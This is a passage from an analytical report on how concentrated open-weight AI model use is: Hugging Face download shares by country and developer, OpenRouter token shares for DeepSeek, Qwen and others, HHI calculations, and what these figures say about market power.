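The case for decentralisation is that adaptation counts as development. DeepSeek's training changed what its adapted Qwen model could do, and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may produce one that no base developer offers. Hugging Face argues in its spring review that fine-tuning often quickly narrows the performance gap between small models and the leading ones. On this view, base-model attribution means crediting thousands of people's work to the few companies whose models they started from.

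Laufer and colleagues provide some evidence that adapters shape models in their own way. Two models adapted from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, so adapters seem to make similar changes. However, the comparison uses metadata and model pages, and many pages come from templates or automatic tools, so some of the resemblance may be in the documentation rather than the models.

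They also find that derivatives tend to go from supporting many languages to supporting only English. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that having more people adapt models will serve more languages, although a model whose page lists only English may still handle others that its parent had learned. People who adapt models also often replace restrictive commercial licences with looser ones, in many cases breaking the original terms. Base developers evidently don't control everything that happens to their models, however large their share of derivatives.

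The argument against crediting adapters is that they depend on the base developer's decisions, which they can rarely afford to change. The base developer chooses the model's size, most of its training text and how it splits words into tokens. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples leaves most of this in place, and many uploads involve no training. If the 151,448 Qwen derivatives include the 28,531 GGUF conversions, nearly a fifth of them only repackage an existing model.

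Dependence is easiest to see among the largest models. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open-weight releases above 100 billion parameters built on Chinese models, according to Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) account of Hugging Face's summer report. "Built on" here covers quantization, format conversion and adaptation to particular chips as well as fine-tuning. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model of this size. The main original American models came from only three companies: Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI.

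A rising number of uploaders is therefore good evidence that adaptation has spread, but weak evidence about who can train a base model. The number could keep rising even if only one organisation still released new base models.

People who adapt models depend much more on base developers as a group than on Qwen alone. Mistral, Meta and Qwen each had the largest share of new derivatives at some point in little more than two years, so people are willing to change base models. If Alibaba stopped releasing new models, they could keep using the existing ones or start their next project from Llama, Gemma or GPT-OSS. They would have to repeat their training if they switched, because an adapter made for one base model generally doesn't work with another, but they could reuse their data and much of what they had learned. If every base developer stopped, few people who adapt models could afford to train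 a replacement.

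## Has concentration among countries fallen, or has the lead passed from the United States to China?

Both have happened, depending on which models are counted. Across all kinds of models on the Hub, the United States has lost most of the share it had in 2021, and no other country has come close to replacing it. Among language models, the lead has passed from Europe to the United States and then to China, and downloads are more concentrated by country than they were in early 2025, when the United States was ahead.

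### From American dominance to a narrow Chinese lead

Before late 2022, American organisations had more than 60% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The country HHI was about 0.6 in 2021, which implies a US share of about 72% if one other country had all the remaining downloads, and about 77% if they were spread across many countries.

After the release of Stable Diffusion, online communities and then individual users took much of the American share. China's rise came later, mostly in 2025. Longpre and colleagues rank countries over all five years and for models created in the final year.

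| Share of downloads | June 2020 to August 2025 | Models created in the year to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |

China leads the United States by only 1.3 percentage points in the latest year, and DeepSeek and Qwen account for 14.2 points of China's 17.1% share. Countries with smaller shares may depend on a single account. The United Kingdom's 3.6% equals the share of the account listed as stable-diffusion, and India's 3.4% equals that of strangerzonehf. If these matches are more than coincidence, one popular uploader can raise a country several places in the ranking without any wider change in its AI industry.

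### What a headquarters shows

Longpre and colleagues assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, which they looked up on its website. They labelled organisations with no main office "Online" or "International". They did not assign countries to individuals, to protect their privacy.

The team acknowledge that this rule can't represent multinational teams, companies with staff around the world, or uploads of somebody else's model. For example, a Google researcher in Zurich counts towards the United States, while a student in Beijing who publishes under her own name isn't counted towards any country.

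Sources can disagree even about where a company is based. Lambert and Brand classify Hugging Face as European, while Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, calls it New York-based. Lambert and Brand also place AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States.

These two choices hardly matter. In Lambert and Brand's list, Europe consists of Mistral and Hugging Face. Mistral had 124 million downloads by January 2026 and Europe had 163 million by March, so Hugging Face accounts for at most 39 million. Counting all of those downloads under the United States instead would raise the country HHI by about 0.01.

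How lmstudio-community is classified matters much more. This repackager accounts for 16.4% of downloads in the latest year, more than two-thirds of the combined share of international and online groups. If it were headquartered in France, France's share would rise from 1.0% to 17.4% and overtake China's.

### Developers without a country

Unaffiliated users and international or online groups together account for 57.6% of downloads in the latest year, so the measured concentration among countries depends largely on how an analyst treats them.

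| Treatment of the two groups | HHI, five years | HHI, latest year | Effective number of countries, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group counts as one country | 0.25 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Each group counts as many tiny units | 0.09 | 0.06 | 18 |
| Both groups left out | 0.34 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

In the latest year, the two groups contribute 0.338² + 0.238² = 0.171 to the first index, three-quarters of its value. Counting them as many tiny units removes this contribution and leaves only the squared shares of real countries, which sum to 0.057. Leaving them out also means rescaling the other shares, because downloads with a known country are 42.4% of all downloads. China's share becomes 17.1/42.4 = 40%, the American share becomes 37%, and the index becomes 0.057/0.424² = 0.32.

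Each treatment rests on an assumption that is hard to believe. The first assumes that all unaffiliated users are in the same place. The second assumes that hardly any two of them are in the same country, and it also splits up lmstudio-community, which would add 0.027 if counted as a single unit. The third assumes that developers without a country are distributed like the organisations that have one. This seems the most sensible for a question about countries, but it applies a pattern from less than half of the downloads to all of them.

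The true figure could be almost anywhere in between, or higher. If everyone without a listed country lived in China, the HHI would be 0.59.

The long decline since 2021 is better supported, because the index falls by more than half under all three treatments of unaffiliated users. These users had 16.5% of downloads in the team's annotated sample up to the end of 2022. Counted as a single unit, they would add only about 0.03 to the country HHI of that time. The HHI for 2021 is therefore about 0.57 if they are counted as tiny units, and about 0.8 if they are left out. Both estimates are rough, since the sample covers a longer period and the crediting rules may differ.

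The rise in 2025 is less certain. Longpre and colleagues attribute it to Chinese developers, but China's 17.1% contributes only 0.029 to the index of 0.23, about half as much as the international and online groups contribute. They don't say whether their chart of national concentration counts these groups as countries. If it does, some of the apparent rise among countries may come from the popularity of lmstudio-community.

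The table also shows that the HHI can barely change when the leading country does. With the two groups left out, the United States has 55% of the five-year total and China 13%, while in the latest year China has 40% and the United States 37%. The HHI is 0.34 for the five-year total and 0.32 for the latest year. It adds up the squared shares regardless of which country holds each one, so a change of leader needs separate evidence.

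### Four figures for China

Published figures for China's share run from 17% to 56%. The most widely quoted is 41%, which Hugging Face gave in its spring 2026 review as the share "in the past year". The text of the review doesn't define the total used to calculate this share. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a short summary of the review, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

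| China's share | Source | Period | What makes up the total | Repeat downloads | China's share of the Chinese and American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Year to August 2025 | All kinds of model created in that year, including those with no country | One per user, model and day | 52% |
| 41% | Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated, probably new models | Not stated | 53% |
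| 44.2% | The Decoder, from the public dashboard | 2025 | Popular models up to a year old, including those with no country | All included | 61% |
| 56% | Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models from three regions | All included | 61% |

The last column compares China with the United States alone, and the studies disagree much less on that comparison. China is slightly ahead in the first two rows and well ahead in the other two. The headline figures differ mainly because the share left for everyone else varies so much between studies.

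Developers not assigned to a country account for 57.6% of downloads in the ranking used for the 17.1% figure and 21.1% in the dashboard table that The Decoder reproduced. Lambert and Brand's data has no such group, because it assigns every model to the United States, China or Europe.

Repeat requests probably explain much of the difference between the ranking and the dashboard. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, point out that someone who uses LM Studio needs to download a model only once to keep using it. Removing repeats therefore lowers lmstudio-community's download count much less than the counts of the small official Qwen models that automated software downloads repeatedly. Praas and colleagues count more than 750 million downloads of small Qwen2.5 models in 2025, over a quarter of China's total on the dashboard.

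It is harder to tell how Hugging Face calculated its 41% figure for China. Leaving developers without a country out of the ranking for the year to August 2025 gives China 40.3% and the United States 37.3%. Hugging Face's figures are similar, at 41% and 36.5%, so the company may have used the same deduplicated data and excluded the same groups.

The same method may have been used, but the similar numbers don't establish that. The two periods overlap by only about six months, and shares were changing quickly, so the same method would probably not produce nearly identical numbers. The table has other coincidences like this. Excluding groups without a country from the dashboard gives China 56%, the same share Lambert and Brand report, although their figure covers only language models and goes back to 2023.

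In the total behind the 41%, China and the United States together have 77.5%, which leaves 22.5% for all other countries and everyone not assigned to a country. In the deduplicated ranking, the unassigned group alone had more than twice that share. Hugging Face must therefore have left out most of this group, credited its downloads to the developers of the base models, or used raw counts, in which the group's share is smaller. The total also probably includes only recent models, because Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) introduces a chart with the same name, "Downloads 2025", as a comparison of models less than a year old.

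An all-time count would look very different, since the United States still has more than four times China's share in the five-year ranking. Hugging Face's spring review also reports that China has passed the United States in "overall downloads". That claim makes sense if it refers to the past year, and perhaps if it refers to language models.

Two later sources also presented the 41% as current. Guangming Online used it for "the past year" in late July 2026, and Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, used it in August as the current Chinese share of downloads. By then, the year it covers had been over for about six months.

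### Europe, the United States, then China

The change of leader is clearest in Lambert and Brand's data on language models. Europe led in late 2023 because of two Mistral models. The United States took the lead in 2024 with Llama 3. China passed the United States in cumulative downloads in late July 2025.

Shares of new derivatives shifted in the same way. Europe's peaked at 58% in January 2024 and had fallen to 4% by February 2026, while China's rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70%.

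| | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Downloads between those dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million (29%) | 1,150 million (56%) | 1,053 million (62%) |
| United States | 177 million (52%) | 723 million (35%) | 546 million (32%) |
| Europe | 65 million (19%) | 163 million (8%) | 98 million (6%) |
| HHI | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The HHI rose from 0.39 because China's share grew larger than the American share had been and Europe's shrank by more than half. It would not have changed if China and the United States had only swapped shares. The downloads made between the two dates are as concentrated as if two regions had split them equally.

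With only three regions, the index can't fall below 0.33. The rise from 0.39 to 0.45 therefore doubles the distance from an equal split. For the same reason, these values aren't comparable with the 0.23 or 0.06 for the whole Hub, where dozens of countries could have a share. A successful Korean or Canadian model would have no region of its own in Lambert and Brand's scheme. Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard*, which updates the figures daily, uses the same three-way comparison.

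Lambert and Brand stopped removing download spikes from their data in July 2025, so automated traffic to small Qwen models could have inflated China's later growth. That traffic is unlikely to account for all of a gain of more than a billion downloads.

Lambert and Brand attribute China's lead to the quality of its models. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, China's best open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can become a large lead in use, because people who want an open model tend to pick the best one.

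This fits the timing but can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V3 is far too large for most people's computers, and about three-quarters of the downloads in the data are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Arena's top score doesn't show which of these smaller models was best. The number of releases probably mattered too. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 persuaded other Chinese companies to publish their models. Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before.

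Even so, each regional lead has rested largely on one company. Europe's lead rested on Mistral, Meta has about two-thirds of the American total, and Qwen has 82% of the Chinese total. Without Qwen, China would have about 208 million downloads and the United States would lead with 66%. The HHI would be 0.50, slightly higher than it is now. Qwen's success therefore changed which country leads, but national concentration in Lambert and Brand's data would be high with or without it.

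### The lead in 2026

China was still ahead in the autumn of 2026. Qwen alone had just over half of language-model downloads in September, so China had a majority even without counting its other developers.

Chinese laboratories also released the largest open-weight models in the first seven months of the year. According to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report, the largest Chinese release in each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months, no original American model reached 130 billion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Very large models account for only about 1% of downloads, so size is a poor measure of how widely models are used, but it indicates who is willing to publish models that are expensive to train.

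There are some signs of an American recovery. In January 2026, Lambert argued in Interconnects that American laboratories might retake the lead in quality during the year, even if their models remained much less widely used. In July 2026 he described the American role as slowly growing.

The best support for this comes from the larger models. Lambert and Brand's updated Relative Adoption Metric compares each model's downloads with those of the tenth most-downloaded model of its size at the same age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B still had about 20 times the downloads of its comparison model six months after release, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its comparison model throughout. Both American models have few popular rivals in their size class, so they can do very well there without much effect on the national totals.

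American downloads quadrupled in the year to March 2026, from 177 million to 723 million, but the country's share fell because Chinese downloads grew nearly twelvefold. The American role can therefore grow while China's lead widens, so Lambert's remark need not mean that the gap is closing.

A paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives a reason to expect China's lead to last (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*). Most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge little for their services, which brings in users. Wide use then helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users.

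The mechanism is plausible, but the record since 2023 suggests that it is weak or easy to interrupt. Mistral and Meta both had many users and derivatives and should have benefited from the same loop, but each lost the lead within about a year and a half. Qwen's position is stronger than theirs was because it covers more sizes and Alibaba releases models more often, though it would presumably weaken if Alibaba stopped.

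### National programmes

Several governments want models that are neither American nor Chinese. South Korea has gone furthest among the examples in Hugging Face's spring review. The country's National Sovereign AI Initiative, launched in mid-2025, chose five organisations to build competitive domestic models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. In February 2026, three Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending page at the same time.

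Switzerland's national model is Apertus. A reading list in the Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* includes the ETH Zurich AI centre's announcement of version 1.5. Hugging Face also mentions EU-funded projects and British government projects that follow the principle of "public money, public code".

Hugging Face writes that such investments are already paying off. The trending page is limited evidence for this, because it reflects a burst of attention and most new models fade within weeks. Download shares can't yet confirm it either, because the data end in August 2025, when the Korean programme had barely begun. In the year to that month, Switzerland had 0.2% of downloads and South Korea, which was outside the top ten countries, had 0.2% or less.

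New countries would need a great many downloads to change the country HHI much. Suppose ten of them each won 1% of language-model downloads, drawn proportionally from the three existing regions. Those regions would keep 90% of their shares, and the index would fall substantially, from 0.45 to 0.45 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.01², or about 0.37. But 1% of the downloads in the year to March 2026 was 17 million. The Allen Institute for AI, a well-known American non-profit with several generations of open models, had 14.8 million between August 2025 and late March.

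World download share may also be the wrong measure of these programmes' success. Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models developed in their own region, often because those models handle the local language better. A Korean model that served Korean hospitals and ministries well could meet its government's aims while barely changing the international ranking. Whether such programmes make a country independent of foreign developers is a separate question. South Korea has also agreed a data-centre partnership with Reflection AI, an American start-up, which will bring its open-weight models into the country alongside domestic ones.

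## Do figures on models in operation agree with the download figures?

China leads on both measures, but the leading developer differs. Qwen has about half of language-model downloads, while DeepSeek's models process far more text than Qwen's on services that run models for customers. DeepSeek's lead has been unstable. Its share of open-weight tokens on these services fell from three-quarters in June 2025 to less than a third in January 2026, then rose to about two-thirds by December.

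### What a token share measures

Most public data on models in operation come from OpenRouter, a company that offers hundreds of open and closed models through a single interface. When a customer's program sends a prompt and names a model, OpenRouter passes the prompt to a provider that runs the model. It then returns the answer and charges the customer for the tokens in the prompt and the answer. A closed model is usually run by one or two providers, its developer and perhaps a cloud partner, while a popular open-weight model can have more than a dozen. By default, OpenRouter favours cheaper providers.

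A model's token share is its fraction of all the tokens in prompts and answers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also counts the reasoning tokens that some models generate before they answer. It attributes tokens to the model's developer, regardless of who runs the model, so a DeepSeek model on an American company's servers counts as Chinese.

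Token counts depend heavily on the length of requests. In the week to 6 December 2026, OpenRouter processed 235 trillion tokens in 8.16 billion text requests, according to 第一财经's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). That is about 29,000 tokens per request. A year earlier, OpenRouter processed about 1.1 billion requests a week. *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (刘, 2026) gives the weekly token total at that time as 6.18 trillion, which works out to about 5,600 per request.

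Much of the increase probably comes from agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and resend much of the earlier text each time. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) find that the share of OpenRouter's tokens from requests in which a model uses an external tool rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. A developer whose models are popular for this work can have a much larger share of tokens than of requests. In the December week, DeepSeek had 42.2% of tokens and 30.6% of requests.

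OpenRouter handles a small and unusual part of the world's AI use, about 2% of tokens by Borri and colleagues' estimate. In May 2026 it processed about 100 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* notes that the data exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. Borri and colleagues warn that developers and sophisticated users are probably overrepresented, and the average account uses more than five models.

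Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, partly because the data overrepresent models that have no other outlet. Someone who only wants Claude can buy access from Anthropic, but users of a model whose developer sells no access depend more on intermediaries such as OpenRouter.

Free offers can also raise a model's share temporarily. Token use of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash fell by a third in the week to 15 November 2026, its second weekly fall since a free period ended, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* ("Weekly token ranking").

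### Developers spread out while China kept its share

Lambert and Brand use OpenRouter's monthly token counts for the ten most-used open models. Meta's share of these tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because none of its Llama models was still in the top ten, though people were still using some of them. Aubakirova and colleagues count 3.96 trillion tokens for Llama between November 2024 and November 2025, which puts Meta third among open-weight developers.

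DeepSeek took over most of the traffic, peaking at 75.6% in June 2025. By January 2026 its share had fallen to 31.1%, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%. Xiaomi had released its model, MiMo-V2-Flash, only the month before.

The developer HHI was at least 0.57 in June, because DeepSeek's share alone contributed 0.756² = 0.57. In January, DeepSeek and Xiaomi together contributed 0.311² + 0.272² = 0.17. Chinese developers had a combined share of 72.7%, which leaves 14.4% for the other Chinese developers and 27.3% for developers outside China. Even if one developer had the whole 14.4% and another had the whole 27.3%, they would add only 0.095, so the January index was at most about 0.27.

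Concentration among developers therefore fell by more than half in seven months, but China's share did not fall with it. DeepSeek alone gave China at least 75.6% in June, close to the 72.7% in January. China's June share could have been higher, because other Chinese models may also have been in the top ten. But Lambert and Brand describe the Chinese lead as still widening at the end of 2025, which suggests that the June share was not much higher.

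This is a real case of the divergence shown in the earlier three-country example. Xiaomi and other Chinese developers took over much of DeepSeek's share, so China's total share barely changed. The HHI among Chinese developers alone fell from at least 0.57 in June to at most 0.36 in January.

Leaving out models below the top ten inflates all of these shares, but probably doesn't explain the fall. The two months could have been equally concentrated only if the ten listed models accounted for every open-weight token in January and at most 68% of them in June.

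Aubakirova and colleagues, who had data on all models, saw the same change. Two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, at first accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens. The study dates this to late 2024, but R1 only came out in January 2025, so the figure must mostly describe the following months. By late 2025, no single model had more than about 25%, and five to seven models shared most of the use.

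The lead passed to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi models around the turn of the year, according to the investor Tunguz, and later releases from Xiaomi, Qwen and Tencent were also heavily used. DeepSeek then regained a clear lead. Its V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October 2026, as Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. The other four models in the top five, from four different Chinese companies, processed 41 trillion between them. In the last full week of November, an updated version of V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion, more than the rest of the top ten combined.

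Weekly figures can change abruptly. In the week to 7 December, token use fell 28% for the updated DeepSeek model and 65% for Tencent's Hy4 flash. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* also gives 30-day totals, which better match Lambert and Brand's monthly data.

| Ten most-used open models | June 2025 | January 2026 | 30 days to 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's share | 75.6% | 31.1% | 65–70% |
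| China's share | At least 75.6% | 72.7% | 92–97% |
| Developer HHI | At least 0.57 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Country HHI | At least 0.60 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.84–0.94 |

The December column is based on the assumption that all the Chinese models in the ranking are open-weight. On that assumption, only eight of the ten most-used models overall are open. The ranges therefore allow for two more open models, each with no more tokens than the tenth model on the list. If Tencent's model turned out to be closed, DeepSeek's share would be higher.

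By December, concentration had risen among both developers and countries. Developers were nearly as concentrated as in June 2025, and China accounted for almost all of the top ten. The market did diversify in late 2025, but too briefly to count as a lasting change.

### Why Qwen leads in downloads and DeepSeek in tokens

Lambert and Brand write that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show similar distributions, which is fair for countries but describes developers poorly. China was ahead on both measures by August 2025. Qwen is far ahead in downloads, but it had at most 14.4% of the January tokens, which was the combined share of all Chinese developers other than DeepSeek and Xiaomi. No Qwen model was in OpenRouter's top ten for the 30 days to 7 December.

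The two sets of figures differ mainly because of model size. Most of Qwen's downloads are of small models, which people can run themselves without paying a provider. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is too large for that, so most people use it through a service.

The design of these models makes them attractive to providers. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token (37 billion of 671 billion). It therefore does far less computation per token than its total size suggests, but the computer must still hold all the parameters in memory. A provider can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of customers, while someone running the model alone would have to pay for all of it.

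Downloads are therefore most informative about small models, and token shares about large ones. The two agree better when only large models are compared. DeepSeek has the largest share of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, and it also leads in tokens. Hosted use barely registers on the Hub, so Xiaomi could reach 27.2% of tokens while hardly appearing in the download data.

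Scientific papers provide a check that doesn't rely on either platform. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the models that researchers used. Among papers that used a single model family, the share using open-weight models reached 44% in 2026. Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek drove the recent growth, while use of Llama and Mistral declined.

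The answer also depends heavily on whose use is measured. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of papers with Chinese affiliations used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Neither the Hub's data nor OpenRouter's is representative of users worldwide.

### Adding closed models

The shares so far cover only open-weight models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares open-weight models with closed ones on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue collected each model's daily token counts and prices from May to September 2025, multiplied the two to estimate revenue, and matched the models to scores on public benchmarks. When several providers offered the same model, they used the lowest price.

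Open models had 20.7% of tokens on average but only 4.2% of revenue, because they cost about a sixth as much as closed ones. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter and DeepSeek's brought in $76,000. The difference in quality was much smaller, with open models scoring about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions when weighted by use.

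Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try open models, so open models' share of the wider market may be even lower. That is plausible for paid services, but their data exclude models that people run on their own machines, so they can't establish open models' share of all AI use.

The open share of tokens has since risen sharply. Tunguz put it at 69.1% on OpenRouter in June 2026. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service for businesses. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows the open share rising from 11% in April to 36% in July. These figures count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the full share was probably higher.

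Open models' share of spending is still much smaller than their share of tokens. The table below includes an estimate by the broker CLSA, from 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026). CLSA's figures are for Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. The last column compares the group's average price per token with the average for all other models.

| Service and period | Group | Tokens | Spending | Relative price |
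|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | Open models | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Four open-weight developers | 36% | 9% | 17% |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | Chinese models | 65% | 30% | 23% |

Which company leads also depends on the measure. DeepSeek had about a quarter of Vercel's tokens in July, while Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending. On OpenRouter, four American developers together still received slightly more requests than four Chinese ones in early December (46.9% to 43.9%), although the Chinese models processed far more tokens.

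Even a large fall in concentration among open-weight developers may have little effect on concentration in the whole market. The identity that links developers to countries also applies to open-weight developers as a group. They account for 21% of tokens, so a fall in their own HHI from 0.57 to 0.27 would lower the HHI of the whole market by 0.21² × 0.30, or about 0.013. Their share of revenue is only 4.2%, so the same fall would lower the market's HHI by revenue by about 0.0005.

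Open-weight models now add substantially to concentration on OpenRouter, measured in tokens. DeepSeek's 42.2% share in early December contributes 0.18 to the HHI of all models, open and closed. On Vercel, measured in spending, concentration still comes almost entirely from closed models. Anthropic alone contributes 0.42 to the HHI there, while all the open-weight developers together contribute less than 0.01.

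### How open models can restrain prices

Open-weight models can lower prices even when a single developer makes most of them. Any company with suitable hardware can run the same weights, so providers compete to sell an identical product. Nagle and Yue found 16 providers for DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, but only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. A provider that raises its price for DeepSeek-V3 loses customers to the other 15, and loses them faster because OpenRouter favours cheaper providers. This competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, whatever the HHI among developers.

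The effect on closed models is less direct. Their developers have no rivals selling the same model, but customers may switch to an open one that is good enough. This restrains prices only if the open model is a close substitute and customers are willing to switch.

Nagle and Yue estimate that open models took 27 weeks to match the best closed model's score on the science test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. Many customers still kept using closed models that cost more and scored lower than an open alternative. Nagle and Yue calculate that switching these customers would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved the market about $24.8 billion in 2025.

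That estimate is best read as an upper limit on what customers were losing. It counts a model as better if it scores higher on benchmarks, but a business may also care about reliability, security or where the developer is based. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't separate these reasons from habit or ignorance. Open models' share of tokens later surged, which suggests that at least some of the reluctance to use them was temporary.

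Vercel's figures show that customers do switch models. The average price per token fell by 13.6% in July 2026, entirely because customers moved to cheaper models. With June's mix of models, it would have stayed about the same. Customers can switch by editing one line of code, and three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix that month. Some of the movement was between closed models from the same developer. At OpenAI, for example, most of the new traffic went to its cheapest GPT-5 model.

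There is little sign that competition is restraining prices at the expensive end of the market. Anthropic's average price rose from 3.4 times that of the other developers in June to 4.4 times in July, and the company kept about two-thirds of spending. Vercel concludes that price competition is mostly "in the part of the market with the least money in it".

Two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, have begun to compete for more valuable work. They accounted for nearly all of the growth in open models' share of Vercel's spending in July. Their price per token was more than eleven times DeepSeek's.

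Over a longer period, running language models has become cheaper and the market for it less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the market's HHI fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in three years, and that from May 2024 competition replaced technical progress as the main force speeding up the fall in prices. Open models probably contributed, but closed developers were also competing with each other, and the timing alone can't show how much of the fall was due to each.

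## How much power does a large share of downloads give?

The November 2025 preprint of *Economies of Open Intelligence* described a "fundamental rebalancing of economic power" and a possible "new consolidation of market power" around DeepSeek and Qwen. In the revised version, Longpre and colleagues referred to "usage share" instead and changed the heading "Concentration of Power" to "Usage Concentration", but kept the download figures behind these statements the same.

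The team now say they use economic indices only to summarise how concentrated usage is, and they caution against reading shares as geopolitical strength or commercial value. The title still refers to tracing "power", but the new explanation fits the evidence better. In economics, market power usually means the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. Download logs contain no prices, and they don't show who would find it hard to switch to another model.

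Kaffee and Longpre, who helped write the preprint, made a broader claim a month later. In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (2025), they argue that the most widely adopted open models will determine which languages work well, which cultural assumptions software contains and whose companies set technical defaults. This influence doesn't depend on prices, but download counts can't establish that it exists.

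### From a share to power

Even a very large share of downloads gives the leading developer little hold over its users unless they depend on it, switching would be hard for them, and the developer can exploit this, for example by charging more. People who treat a large share as power usually assume that all three conditions hold.

Downloading a model creates less dependence on its developer than subscribing does. A customer of a closed model loses access when the developer withdraws it, but a company with a saved copy of Qwen3-8B can keep running it whatever Alibaba does. The company may still need Alibaba's next model, because a saved model doesn't learn about new events or programming tools. How soon it needs one depends on the job. A model that sorts invoices may be good enough for years, while a company that sells programming assistants could lose customers within months if its rivals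 offer better ones.

Users of chat models can often switch to another model easily, but switching is often hard for companies with large search indexes or many adapters. Even when switching is hard, the developer may gain nothing from it. For instance, the publisher of the search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can't start charging for copies that companies already have.

A developer can lose its lead while keeping most of its users, so the quick succession of leaders does not by itself show that users can leave. Mistral and Meta each lost first place within about a year and a half, but in The Stochastic Parrot's figures, Meta's monthly downloads fell by only a fifth in the year to September 2026. Its share fell from about 16% to 4.6%, mostly because downloads of other developers' models grew. If Meta's downloads had held steady, its share would still have fallen to 5.7%.

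Some of Meta's remaining downloads are probably automated, so they don't prove that its users stayed. Still, the figures fit a market in which new users choose freely and many existing users don't switch. Kaffee and Longpre's remark that leadership can change within a single model generation may be true only among new users.

Even users who can't easily switch are hard to exploit once the weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that developers lose control of a model when they publish it. Other companies can host the model and compete on price. For example, Together AI runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own servers in the United States (华尔街见闻, *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* ["Kimi asks Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% share"]), so Moonshot can't switch them off.

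A developer controls what it releases next and on what terms, so its power over users depends mostly on how much they need its future models.

### Holding back the best models

Alibaba kept the weights of its top-tier Qwen models closed from late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In March 2026, Junyang Lin, who had led Qwen's research and its open releases, resigned. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) suspected that a reorganisation had prompted the resignation but hadn't confirmed it, and feared that Qwen3.5 might be the team's last open family. Alibaba then released several closed models in quick succession. The Decoder attributed the change to Alibaba's wish for more revenue from business customers.

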